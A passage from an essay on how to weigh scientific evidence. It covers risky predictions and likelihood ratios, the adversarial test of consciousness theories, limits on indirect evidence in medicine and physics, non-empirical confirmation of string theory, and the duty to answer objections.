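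Lakatos also thought that scientists reject a theory only when they have a better one. The Mercury case fits this well, since astronomers knew about the discrepancy for 56 years and gave up Newton's account of gravity only after Einstein had replaced it. But the rule also lets defenders of a theory with no serious rival keep defending it indefinitely.

### What makes a test count?

Popper argued that a successful prediction counts for a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who didn't believe the theory would have expected something else. In 1846 Le Verrier could have predicted that Uranus would still be off its calculated path a year later. That would have been safe, because Uranus had been off its path for decades. The prediction he did make, that an astronomer would find an uncharted object in one small patch of sky, was risky because people who didn't believe his theory would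 not have expected one there.

The likelihood ratio gives much the same result, as long as there is a rival theory to compare. The English astronomer George Airy suspected that gravity might depart slightly from Newton's law at great distances. On either account, Uranus would almost certainly keep straying from its predicted path, so suppose the probability of that was 0.99 on both. The ratio is then 1, and the safe prediction doesn't favour either explanation.

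For the risky prediction, suppose that a search had an even chance of succeeding if Le Verrier was right, because his orbit was only approximate and the planet was faint, and a one in a thousand chance of finding a planet there if Airy was right and Le Verrier's planet did not exist. The ratio of these chances is 0.5 divided by 0.001, or 500. Once the planet was found, someone who had thought Airy's explanation ten times as likely as Le Verrier's should think Le Verrier's fifty times as likely as Airy's.

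Finding no planet would have mattered much less. The likelihood ratio for that result is 0.5 divided by 0.999, or about a half, so odds of 1 to 10 would have fallen to about 1 to 20. Under Popper's rule, the prediction would still have been refuted, although on these figures the search had an even chance of missing a real planet.

Popper's standard and the likelihood ratio also disagree when serious rivals make the same surprising prediction. Physicists who thought gravity acts directly across empty space would have told Galle to look in the same place as those who thought a medium transmits it. Finding Neptune there didn't help to choose between these views, just as the puddle didn't help to choose between the leaking joint and the groundwater.

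Popper rejected the idea of making theories probable. He argued that a universal theory has a probability of zero, because it makes endless predictions and one has to multiply their probabilities together. Even if each has a probability of 0.99, the product for a thousand of them is about 0.00004. Whiting (2012), in *Problems with Popper*, objects that this treats all events as independent, which would mean that no event is evidence about any other. Whiting's article is a polemic, but he is right about this. An astronomer who has predicted Jupiter's position correctly a thousand times has good reason to expect the next prediction to succeed. The dispute doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, which depends only on the probability of the observation on each theory.

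According to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would probably have produced a less favourable result had the claim been false. Galle's search was severe by this standard. He had a new star chart of that part of the sky, and if there had been no planet, he would almost certainly have found no object that wasn't on the chart.

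The tester's plans can affect how severe a test is, but they don't affect the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone reports nine heads and three tails as evidence that a coin favours heads. That result is 4.8 times as probable for a coin that lands heads three times in four as it is for a fair coin, whether the tester planned to make exactly 12 tosses or to go on until the third tail. But a fair coin gives nine or more heads in 12 tosses about 7.3 per cent of the time, and nine or more heads before the third tail only 3.3 per cent of the time. The same report therefore comes from a more severe test if the tester planned to stop at the third tail.

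Defenders of likelihoods reply that a tester's private intentions can't change what the tosses are evidence of. Mayo answers that these intentions determine how easily the test could have misled us. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good enough can usually get an impressive result from a fair coin.

The two approaches also differ on theories that people invent after seeing the data. Suppose I turn over the top card of a shuffled pack, find the ace of diamonds, and propose that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds. The card is 52 times as probable on my theory as on the theory that the pack is ordinary. People who use likelihoods accept this but say that my theory was extremely improbable to begin with. In Mayo's view, I have not tested the theory at all, because I would have found a theory that fit equally well whatever card I turned over.

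Judging how severe a test is is difficult because the tester must know what would probably happen if the claim were false. This is manageable for "this coin favours heads", but "Newton's theory is false" covers too many possibilities to yield a probability. Mayo therefore recommends testing smaller claims one at a time, which may leave the larger contested claim untested.

There seems to be a strong case for considering the tester's plans when a theory is contested. Readers usually see only the analysis that a researcher chose to publish, and the researcher often has a favourite theory. Preregistration helps because researchers put their predictions and methods in a public archive before they analyse the data, so others can check what they had planned. But they can still choose a test that their theory was bound to pass. Involving opponents in designing the test helps with that.

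### Two theories of consciousness on trial

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and write down what each expects. In the best-known recent example, the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of consciousness. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They note that support for any one theory had often depended heavily on which methods the researchers chose.

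According to global neuronal workspace theory, most of the brain's work is local and unconscious. Information becomes conscious when it passes a threshold and the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it across a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The theory's supporters call this amplification "ignition". The theory's chief architect, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, regards thinking as a core part of being conscious, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023).

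Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts from features that he thinks every experience has, such as being unified. It identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole. A quantity called phi measures how far that power exceeds what the system's separate parts would have. Tononi and his colleagues expect phi to be highest towards the back of the cortex because of the anatomy there.

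The project began with a meeting at the Allen Institute in Seattle in early 2018. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, describe how three researchers then worked with the leading theorists for months to agree on experiments and outcomes. These are the predictions that the published test covered:

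| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Prefrontal activity carries information about it | Information is greatest at the back of the cortex, and adding prefrontal activity does not help |
| How long they see it | Brief prefrontal ignition when a picture appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the picture |
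| Links between areas | Brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects | Sustained synchrony between those face or object areas and the early visual areas |

The two sides also agreed on how much each prediction mattered. For example, they did not consider the top right prediction critical, because integrated information theory concerns information that exists for the system itself, and an outside observer's success in reading that information is only a rough guide to it.

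Of the 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI scans, which locate activity well but are slow. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields and follows rapid changes. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which give a much cleaner signal but only from where the electrodes are.

Participants looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture was easy to see, faced left, right or forwards, and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, participants had to spot two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. In that example, letters were irrelevant to the task, but participants still saw them. Both theories are about being conscious of something rather than doing something with it, so their predictions should also hold for the irrelevant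 pictures.

Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. For the two methods that used healthy volunteers, they developed their analysis on a third of the usable data and then applied it to the rest. They had too few patients with electrodes to split the data this way.

Both theories did fairly well on the first prediction when it was tested with categories. From the electrode recordings, a computer program could detect whether someone was looking at a face or an object with over 95 per cent accuracy at the back of the cortex and about 70 per cent in the prefrontal cortex; guessing would give 50. The program could also detect which way a face was pointing with about 95 per cent accuracy from electrodes at the back, but it could not do so from the prefrontal electrodes. For face direction, the magnetic recordings gave a prefrontal accuracy of 35 per cent, against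 33 for guessing, and even that may have been signal leaking from elsewhere. Participants could see which way the faces pointed, so according to the workspace theory the prefrontal cortex should have held that information.

The pass mark for this prediction was somewhat unclear. When Ferrante and colleagues introduce the prediction, they say that a theory had to succeed with both category and orientation. In their discussion, they describe a more lenient approach, in which success with either was enough to avoid failure.

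The results on duration supported integrated information theory. At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture, though information about which way a face pointed faded after about half a second. The results counted against the workspace theory, which predicted that the prefrontal cortex would respond once when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared. In that region, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted combination. A looser exploratory analysis found one electrode with roughly the right pattern, but its responses came too early.

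Neither theory passed the test of links between brain areas by the measure both sides had agreed on. Integrated information theory had predicted sustained, high-frequency synchrony between the face or object areas and the early visual areas, but the observed synchrony was brief and at low frequencies. The workspace theory had predicted prefrontal links, but these did not appear in the right period. They did appear in an exploratory analysis that used a different measure, which gives the theory some support, though less than a planned test would.

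The evidence for the workspace theory's worst failure is stronger than the evidence for its rival's. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the same pictures appeared, and the statistical method detected the on-and-off pattern at ten sites elsewhere in the brain. The method would therefore probably have detected prefrontal ignition when the pictures disappeared, if there had been any. The test for the sustained synchrony that the rival predicted was weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The electrode data gave likelihood ratios of 1.15 to 4.9 in favour of no such synchrony, and a ratio of 1.15 is very weak evidence. The magnetic recordings gave ratios above 3.

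### How each side took the results

The consortium did not declare a winner. It followed Lakatos in treating failed predictions as challenges to a theory, and invited readers to weigh the evidence. It also noted that each theory has a mathematical or computational core that is hard to test directly. The experiment tested claims about where and when the brain carries out what the core describes, so theorists could change those claims and keep the core. In the protocol, integrated information theory's claim about the back of the cortex is already called an auxiliary prediction.

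Supporters of integrated information theory argued that the results agreed with their main claim, that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They thought the missing synchrony was quite possibly due to the small number of electrodes, and suggested that they might have predicted the wrong frequencies. They also complained that the final analysis departed from the registered plan, which was to use only sites that stayed active the whole time a picture was shown. The analysts had included sites that were active for any part of that time. This complaint is serious because including briefly active sites would make sustained synchrony harder to find.

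*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* defends the workspace theory. It emphasises that ignition occurred when pictures appeared, at about the predicted time, even when the pictures were irrelevant to the task. It adds that the experiment could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern how conscious and unconscious processing differ, because participants could clearly see every picture.

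That is a fair description of the experiment's limits, and the protocol included a second experiment in which distraction would keep people from noticing some of the pictures. But it does not explain why there was no ignition when the pictures disappeared. Melloni and colleagues wrote in one part of the protocol that they expected ignition at that point if the participant consciously noticed the disappearance, and in another that it would "possibly" occur. Under the final rules, its absence counted as a challenge to the theory. A defender can still appeal to the earlier qualifications, which is a good reason to remove them before the experiment starts.

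Both sides have agreed to further tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice by a team that includes Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson of the first test is about measurement rather than the theories. That seems at least half right, since much of the remaining disagreement is about what 12 electrodes could have detected.

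### The charge of pseudoscience

The consortium announced its first results in New York in June 2023. That September, 124 researchers published an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to press coverage that presented it as a leading theory that had passed a serious test. In their view, the experiment had tested only some peripheral claims, which other theories shared, and not the theory as a whole. They also disliked the theory's implications, including that an inactive grid of simple electronic switches could be conscious.

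Many people who doubted the theory thought the letter went too far. The philosopher David Chalmers, a member of the consortium, agreed that the theory had many problems but compared the label to using a nuclear weapon in a regional dispute. The argument resumed in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, where a large group of critics again argued that the theory's core claims were untestable. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the critics were really defending a different approach, which treats consciousness as a kind of computation. Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth argued against the label in the same journal.

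Integrated information theory is not "unfalsifiable" if the word means that no observation would count against any part of a theory. Its prediction of sustained synchrony failed, and Ferrante and colleagues point out that this prediction was fairly distinctive.

The word can also mean that observations count only against the auxiliary assumptions and never against the core, which is a much better objection. To calculate phi, one has to compare a system with its divided parts, and even the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways. Nobody can calculate phi exactly for a human brain, so nobody can check whether it is highest at the back of the cortex. Nobody knows how to find out whether a grid of switches is conscious, either.

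However, the consortium says that the core of the workspace theory is also hard to test directly. Critics who call integrated information theory pseudoscience for this reason need to explain why the same charge doesn't apply to the workspace theory. It seems more accurate to judge the parts of integrated information theory separately, as *Illuminating consciousness* does when it describes the theory as empirically grounded but notes that people contest some of its claims as unfalsifiable.

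### What to write down beforehand

Vulcan is a good example of a theory that lacked an agreed stopping point. Le Verrier calculated that the planet might cross the Sun on 22 March 1877. Observers watched and saw nothing, and he died that September still believing in it. In 1860 he might have written something like this:

> If one planet, rather than a swarm of small bodies, causes the discrepancy in Mercury's motion, observers at total eclipses will find an uncharted object at least as bright as a fourth-magnitude star within ten degrees of the Sun. If three expeditions with clear skies have not found one by the end of 1875, I will accept that there is no such planet. Three astronomers, one chosen by me and one by my critics, will decide whether the skies were clear enough.

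The observation here is an uncharted object near the Sun, and the brightness and distance set the threshold, so that not just any faint speck counts as a success. The date matters because "astronomers will find Vulcan" could never be proved wrong without a deadline. A theory about the distant future needs something people can observe sooner, and a reason to think it bears on the later event.

The rival explanation is the swarm of small bodies. Naming it shows what the test can settle, since a search that found nothing would count against a single planet but would not rule out the swarm or a change to Newton's law. Judges are needed because someone always has to decide whether the conditions were good enough. The consciousness researchers had neutral analysts but left the final judgement to their readers, and each camp could decide for itself which assumption to give up.

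Before the test, both sides should also list the auxiliary assumptions they accept. In the consciousness experiment, they could have agreed how many electrodes in the early visual areas were needed for an absence of synchrony to count as evidence. If they had agreed on 50, everyone would have known before seeing the results that 12 were too few to settle the matter.

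## How direct is the evidence, and what does indirectness cost?

Evidence is less direct when more assumptions lie between the observation and the claim, and when those assumptions are less well supported. For example, an electrode in the brain of a patient with epilepsy records a voltage. To treat that voltage as evidence about consciousness, a researcher has to assume that it reflects what nearby neurons are doing and that the patient sees pictures much as other people do.

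Directness is therefore a matter of degree. Even the builder who opens the wall and sees water running from the joint assumes that he didn't crack it while opening the wall, but he could check that in a minute. If he instead infers the leak from a failed joint next door, he assumes that both pipes have aged alike, which is much easier to doubt. Wegener had matching rocks and fossils on opposite coasts but no reliable measurement of a continent moving. People who argue from today's AI systems to future ones also rely on an assumption they cannot yet check.

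### The limit on indirect evidence

Suppose a plumber checks her records for the cellar owner's street and finds that most joints of this make failed within twenty years. Let E be that observation and H the theory that the owner's joint leaks. E bears on H only through an intermediate claim, M, that joints of this make usually fail by that age. Suppose M has a probability of 0.9 if the owner's joint leaks and 0.3 if it doesn't.

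Once we know whether M is true, the records make no further difference to H, so:

P(E | H) = P(E | M) × P(M | H) + P(E | not-M) × P(not-M | H)

Putting not-H in place of H gives P(E | not-H), and dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio. If the records would look like this with probability 0.95 when M is true and 0.05 when it is false, the ratio is:

(0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.86 / 0.32 ≈ 2.7

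Better records would hardly help. The best possible records are ones that could never look like this if M were false. P(E | not-M) is then zero, P(E | M) cancels, and the ratio becomes:

P(M | H) / P(M | not-H) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3

Any chance of getting the same records without M pulls the ratio back towards 1, so evidence of this kind can provide a ratio of at most 3. If the owner began by giving the leak one chance in four, the plumber's records would raise that to about 47 per cent, and records of joints in other people's houses, however many, could not raise it past 50 per cent.

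Evidence against the theory has a different limit. If the plumber proved that M was false, the ratio would be 0.1 divided by 0.7, or one seventh. On these figures, learning that such joints rarely fail would be stronger evidence against the leak than learning that they usually fail would be for it.

Each further assumption lowers the limit. Suppose the plumber has records only from another town, and the link between joint failures there and here also has probabilities of 0.9 against 0.3. The limit drops from 3 to 1.75, and a third link of the same strength would lower it to about 1.4. The limit depends entirely on the links between the intermediate claims and the theory, but people who argue about indirect evidence often concentrate on how reliable the observation is.

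The limit applies only if the observation bears on the theory in no other way. If the same careless workman fitted every joint in the street, his workmanship also connects the failures next door to the owner's joint, and the calculation would have to include that connection.

### How medicine marks evidence down

Medical evidence is often indirect because researchers measure something easier to track than what patients care about, or study patients who differ from the ones a doctor has to treat. Many researchers rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, explains that GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers look for five problems: bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, selective publication and indirectness.

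Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, define indirectness as a mismatch between the question and the best available studies. A reviewer first writes down the patients, treatment, alternative and outcome that the question concerns, then asks whether the studies differ from these in a way that would probably change the size of the effect. A difference in patients' ages usually doesn't lower the certainty rating, because relative effects seldom vary much with age. Indirectness is more likely to lower the rating by one level, or even two, when the studies measured a surrogate, a stand-in for the outcome that matters.

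For example, kidney failure disturbs the body's calcium and phosphate, which can lead to broken bones. If a trial shows only that a drug improves calcium and phosphate levels, reviewers should take two levels off the rating of its evidence about fractures. Bone density is probably a better guide to fractures, so a trial that measured it might lose only one level. The surrogate has the same role as the plumber's M, and how many levels reviewers take off depends on how reliably a change in the surrogate leads to a change in the real outcome.

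Evidence can also become indirect over time. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. The omicron variant then replaced the strains the trial patients had caught, and the antibodies worked much less well against it in the laboratory. Nobody had tested the drugs on patients with omicron, but a World Health Organization panel judged that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs.

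The same trial can be direct evidence for one person and indirect evidence for another. In a trial of more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, inviting people for a colonoscopy cut their risk of colorectal cancer by 18 per cent, although many of them never went. That is direct evidence for a health minister deciding whether to send out invitations, but a patient wants to know how much having the test reduces the risk. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that reduction at 45 per cent. This is more direct evidence for the patient, but it is more open to bias, because people who turn up for screening may differ from people who don't.

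Indirect evidence is sometimes better than direct evidence. Reviewers wanted to know whether dialysis patients would bleed more with mechanical heart valves than with valves made from animal tissue, but studies of those patients provided only very low-certainty evidence. Because patients with mechanical valves have to take blood thinners, the reviewers turned to five randomised trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other groups. People on warfarin bled about three times as often as people on a placebo. The reviewers lowered the rating of this evidence because it was indirect, but still rated its certainty as moderate.

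GRADE's levels are coarse, and two careful panels could disagree about whether to rate evidence from a surrogate down by one level or two. Guyatt and colleagues note that reviewers could instead quantify the link and model the result, but they think the gain would be marginal. That may be right for a panel with dozens of outcomes to rate, but when a whole theory depends on a single link, it seems worth at least guessing the two probabilities that set the limit.

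### How weak evidence adds up

A theory can escape the limit if several lines of evidence support it, each relying on a different intermediate claim. The classic case is the evidence for atoms. Around 1900 nobody could see atoms, and some eminent scientists still doubted that they existed. Those who believed in them wanted to know Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, such as two grams of hydrogen.

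In 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin began measuring tiny grains of resin in water, which jiggle constantly in what scientists call Brownian motion. If moving molecules cause the jiggling, the grains should behave like enormous molecules themselves and thin out with height, as air does in the atmosphere. The theory gives this relation:

ln(n₀ / n) = N × m × g × h / (R × T)

Here n₀ and n are the numbers of grains in equal volumes at two levels a height h apart, m is the mass of a grain less that of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. Perrin could measure or look up everything except N, Avogadro's number. In one experiment the number of grains roughly halved with every 0.03 millimetres of height, whereas air takes more than five kilometres to thin by half. According to *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium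 Statistical Mechanics*, his Brownian-motion experiments of 1908 gave N as 6.7 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

Perrin's book *Les Atomes* (1913) compares thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number, N, ranging from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³. Some came from Brownian motion, others from the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky, the spectrum of hot bodies and the helium that radium gives off. If atoms don't exist, N isn't the number of anything, and there is no obvious reason why such different calculations should agree on it.

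Suppose each determination were only as good as the plumber's records, with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 in favour of atoms. If the determinations were independent, their ratios would multiply, so five would give a ratio of about 140 and all thirteen would give more than 380,000. "Independent" means that learning how one determination came out doesn't change what we expect from the others, whether we assume that atoms exist or that they don't.

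If all thirteen determinations had instead depended on the same intermediate claim, the limit of 3 would apply to the whole set. Even a small chance of a shared error greatly limits the strength of the evidence. Suppose a shared error had a one in fifty chance of making all the values agree in a world without atoms. The agreement then has a probability of at least 0.02 if there are no atoms, so its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 50, however many determinations anyone adds.

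Several of Perrin's determinations depended on the size of the grains, which he could calculate from Stokes's law, a formula for how fast a small ball sinks through a liquid. Nobody knew whether the law held for grains that small. If it didn't, those determinations would all have been wrong, so he also measured the grains in two other ways and got much the same size.

Independent evidence can sustain a theory when one result seems to count against it. In 1908, Victor Henri's films of Brownian motion seemed to contradict Albert Einstein's formula for how far the grains should move. In a recollection reproduced in *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (2007), Perrin says that French physicists readily concluded that Einstein's theory was incomplete or inexact. They still kept the molecular explanation, because Perrin had just shown that his grains thinned out with height as a gas would,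 and that result did not depend on Einstein's formula.

Bas van Fraassen (2009) thinks philosophers have misread what Perrin achieved. In his view, Perrin showed how to measure the quantities in the molecular theory, which is less than showing that molecules are real. All thirteen calculations of N assume that molecules exist, which is a worry, but that assumption does not by itself make the values agree. If it had been false, the calculations could easily have produced thirteen very different numbers.

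Most of the doubters came to accept atoms. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, whom *Albert Einstein* calls an "arch-disbeliever", wrote that he was now convinced there was experimental evidence for the grained nature of matter. Achinstein (2007) notes in *Atom's Empirical Eve* that Duhem never accepted atoms. More direct evidence came later. Scientists can now make images of single molecules and atoms, as *The Milky Way's Supermassive Black Hole* (2017) points out.

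### Can a theory gain support without any tests?

Perrin could do experiments, but string theory is much harder to test. It describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and might unite gravity with the other forces. Chaudhuri (2016), in *On Science, pseudoscience and String theory*, puts the energy needed to reveal its extra dimensions at about 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider reaches 13,000 gigaelectronvolts, which is too low by a factor of nearly 10¹⁵. Many physicists who work on the theory trust it even though they cannot run this test.

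The philosopher Richard Dawid (2017) argues in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* that scientists may have good reasons to trust a theory that has not yet been tested. He describes three kinds of observation that could support such a theory. The first is that scientists have searched hard for another solution to the same problem and found none. The second is that the theory has turned out to explain things it was not designed to explain. The third is that other theories in the field that looked good in the same ways have usually passed when tested.

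String theory doesn't predict any of these observations, so they bear on it only through Dawid's claim that very few theories could fit the existing data and still differ in what future experiments would find. If he is right, scientists will struggle to think of alternatives. Each theory will also tend to solve several problems, because there are more problems than theories, and scientists will often have been right in the past because they had few ways to be wrong. The fewer possible theories there are, the more likely the known one is to be viable, by which Dawid means that its predictions would match all the data anyone could collect within a given range.

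Dawid admits that each observation is weak by itself. Scientists may have found no alternative because they weren't clever enough. The unexpected explanations may reflect a connection between the problems rather than anything about this particular theory. The past success of similar theories may not carry over to one that is much harder to understand. He thinks the observations are much stronger together. Scientists' lack of imagination, for example, can't easily explain why similar theories have usually succeeded, if they have. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. Physicists trusted it almost unanimously before they found the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012.

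However, all three observations support string theory through the same intermediate claim, that few theories are possible, so the limit applies to them as a group. Even if together they make that claim nearly certain, they cannot make string theory more probable than it would be if we knew the claim was true.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013) analysed the most controversial part of this case mathematically in *The No Alternatives Argument*. They proved that failing to find an alternative to a theory raises the theory's probability under certain conditions. The main conditions are that having more alternatives never makes the theory more probable and sometimes makes it less probable, that alternatives are easier to find when there are more of them, and that nobody is certain there are infinitely many.

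A simplified case shows how much the argument can achieve. Suppose a theory has a 20 per cent chance of having no alternatives and an 80 per cent chance of having nine. The probability that it is viable is 90 per cent if it has none and 10 per cent if it has nine, which makes 26 per cent overall. Scientists then search for alternatives and find none.

| Chance that the search would miss all nine alternatives | Probability of the theory after the search |
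|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 67% |

The theorem guarantees an increase in every row, but the increase is significant only if the search was good. It also depends on the initial probabilities. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objected that the argument is significant only if one gerrymanders these probabilities. If the chance of there being no alternatives starts at 1 per cent instead of 20, the search in the middle row raises the theory's probability only from 10.8 to 11.6 per cent. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the initial probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field. This reply makes the argument depend heavily on the field's record, and on whether string theory is similar enough to the theories that succeeded.

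van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, asks why the number of alternatives should affect a theory's probability at all. He sees two possible answers. One is to trust the scientists who chose the theory, which already takes non-empirical evidence for granted. The other is to treat all the theories as equally likely. He also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely theories, five of which imply some background assumption. Ruling out one of the five makes the assumption less likely, and he argues that this should make the other four less likely too. But the assumption became less likely only because that theory was ruled out, so his calculation counts the elimination twice. Counted once, it raises the probability of each of the nine remaining theories from 10 per cent to about 11. He is more convincing when he says that a theory's probability depends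 on why it has few alternatives as well as on how many it has.

### The dispute over string theory

The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk thought arguments like Dawid's were dangerous. In *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), they accused him of "moving the goalposts" by letting theoretical discoveries substitute for observations. They pointed out that experiments have refuted many beautiful theories, including the steady-state theory of the universe, and that physicists may not have found the alternatives to string theory yet. They also thought string theory was too poorly defined to be more than a promise that a unified theory might exist. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* (2015), their demand that scientific theories be testable would disqualify most of the leading theories of the previous forty years.

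Dawid has good replies to some of these objections. Part of the disagreement is about the word "confirmation", which physicists often take to mean that a theory is established beyond reasonable doubt. Dawid means only that its probability has gone up, and he says that non-empirical evidence has never been conclusive in any field of science. He also agrees that beauty is poor evidence, because nobody can measure it and no observation links it to success. He limits his argument to theories that should make testable predictions once physicists understand them well enough.

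He has more trouble with another objection from Ellis and Silk, that gravity may be so unlike the other forces that no single theory covers them all. If so, string theory could be the only possible unified theory and still be wrong. In the simplified case above, this possibility would lower the figure of 0.9, and even a perfect search for alternatives would then prove much less.

The argument may also weaken itself. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that physicists need more rival theories when tests are scarce. If they treat the lack of rivals as good evidence for a theory, they have less reason to look for any, and finding none after a half-hearted search is only weak evidence.

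Ruiz de Olano, in *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, asks whether such arguments support a theory at all or only show that it deserves more work. Dawid replies that the best reason to work on a theory is that it is likely to be viable, so the two questions cannot be fully separated. That is fair, but the evidence he describes seems strong enough to justify spending ten years on string theory, though not yet telling the public that it is probably right.

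### When absence of evidence counts

The no-alternatives argument begins with a search that found nothing. Whether such a search tells us anything depends on what it should have found. As an essay on the website Read the Sequences explains, if seeing something would make a theory more probable, then failing to see it must make the theory less probable. The theory's probability beforehand is a weighted average of its probabilities after the two results, so they cannot both be higher. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is:

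(1 − P(E | H)) / (1 − P(E | not-H))

Suppose dye from the gutter has a 0.95 probability of reaching the cellar floor if the joint leaks, and cannot reach it if the joint is sound. A clean floor is then one twentieth as likely with a leaking joint as with a sound one (0.05 divided by 1), which is strong evidence against a leak.

With fossils, a single failed search is almost no evidence of absence. Suppose that if an extinct species once lived in a region, any one dig has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. A dig that finds nothing then has a ratio of 0.999. Three thousand independent digs that all find nothing have a combined ratio of about 0.05, which is as strong as the evidence from the clean floor. But if every team made the same mistake of digging in rock of the wrong age, all the digs together are no stronger evidence than one.

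In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past use missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding it. He thinks they are justified because a gap prompts them to investigate other assumptions, such as whether the right rocks have survived. That is a good reason to take a gap seriously and do more research, but it doesn't make the gap strong evidence against the theory.

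String theory has a similar gap. It relies on a symmetry that gives every known kind of particle an undiscovered partner, and Ellis and Silk noted that the Large Hadron Collider had found none. Since the theory doesn't fix the partners' masses, its supporters can reply that they are too heavy for the collider to produce. The failure to find them would have been much stronger evidence against the theory if it had predicted a range of masses within the collider's reach.

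If nobody has looked for evidence, finding none is certain whether or not the theory is true, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Guyatt and colleagues complain that medical panels sometimes report "no evidence" for a treatment in children when they mean that nobody has run a trial in children. A lack of trials doesn't count against the treatment, as trials that found no benefit would, and the panel may still have useful indirect evidence from adults.

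## Has the theory answered the standard objections?

A critic can have good reason to doubt a theory even when the evidence for it is good. The owner of the cellar could record puddles after rain for a year and still not answer a surveyor who asks how she has ruled out rising groundwater.

Ralph Johnson, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, thinks an argument with a gap like this is unfinished. He and Anthony Blair helped to found informal logic, the study of everyday argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*. In Johnson's view, an argument needs one tier containing the premises and conclusion and a second, the dialectical tier, in which the arguer replies to well-known objections and rival positions. People argue to persuade others rationally, and those others have often seen the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. An arguer who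 ignores their reasons gives them little cause to change their minds.

Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, adds a reason that would matter even if nobody needed persuading. Reasonable premises can support a conclusion well without guaranteeing it, so there can be good arguments both for and against a claim. In her example, a good argument that Canada should not sell China a nuclear reactor doesn't rule out a good argument that it should. Someone who has read only the first argument can't tell whether the second is stronger.

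Readers often can't supply the missing objections themselves. Govier describes a study by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who asked 160 people aged 14 to 70 what causes unemployment, failure at school and the return of ex-prisoners to crime. Half of them, including one who said "I seem to have covered everything," could not state any objection to their own view.

### Does the duty ever end?

Johnson (2000), in *In Response To*, names two problems that Govier raised for his proposal. The Discrimination Problem is how to specify which objections an arguer must answer. The Regress Problem is that if every argument needs replies to objections, and every reply is itself an argument, then every reply needs further replies, without end. *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002) quotes her description of this regress as "a staircase that mounts forever".

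Govier still agrees with Johnson that objections are important, but she asks less of arguers than he does. An arguer has an Exhaustive Case at a given date if she has dealt with every objection and rival position that anyone has raised by then. The date matters because someone could finish answering every objection on 30 November 1997 and learn of a new one the next day. An arguer has a Good Case if she has dealt with the significant objections and rival positions. An objection is significant if it would destroy the argument if correct, or if the audience takes it seriously, even when the arguer thinks it is silly.

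The regress is also less worrying in practice, because a reply needs a defence only when somebody objects to it. If the owner measures the groundwater and the surveyor finds no fault with her measurement, they can stop.

Aikin (2018) reports in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal* that the philosopher Jonathan Adler rejects the duty to answer objections altogether. Adler thinks the duty would take up too much of arguers' time, and that someone with good reason to think an objection fails may dismiss it without explaining why. On this view, a physicist who gets a letter about a perpetual motion machine does not have to find the mistake in the drawings. Aikin replies that the person who raised the objection still has no reason to accept the conclusion, and will see the expert's silence as dogmatism.

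Adler seems right about what the physicist may believe. But a theory's maturity depends on whether other people can test and judge it, and they cannot judge a reply that she keeps to herself. The duty to reply publicly is easier to meet because, as Adler points out, the work can be divided, so the reply does not have to come from the physicist herself. One textbook can explain why perpetual motion machines fail, and every physicist can then refer people to it.

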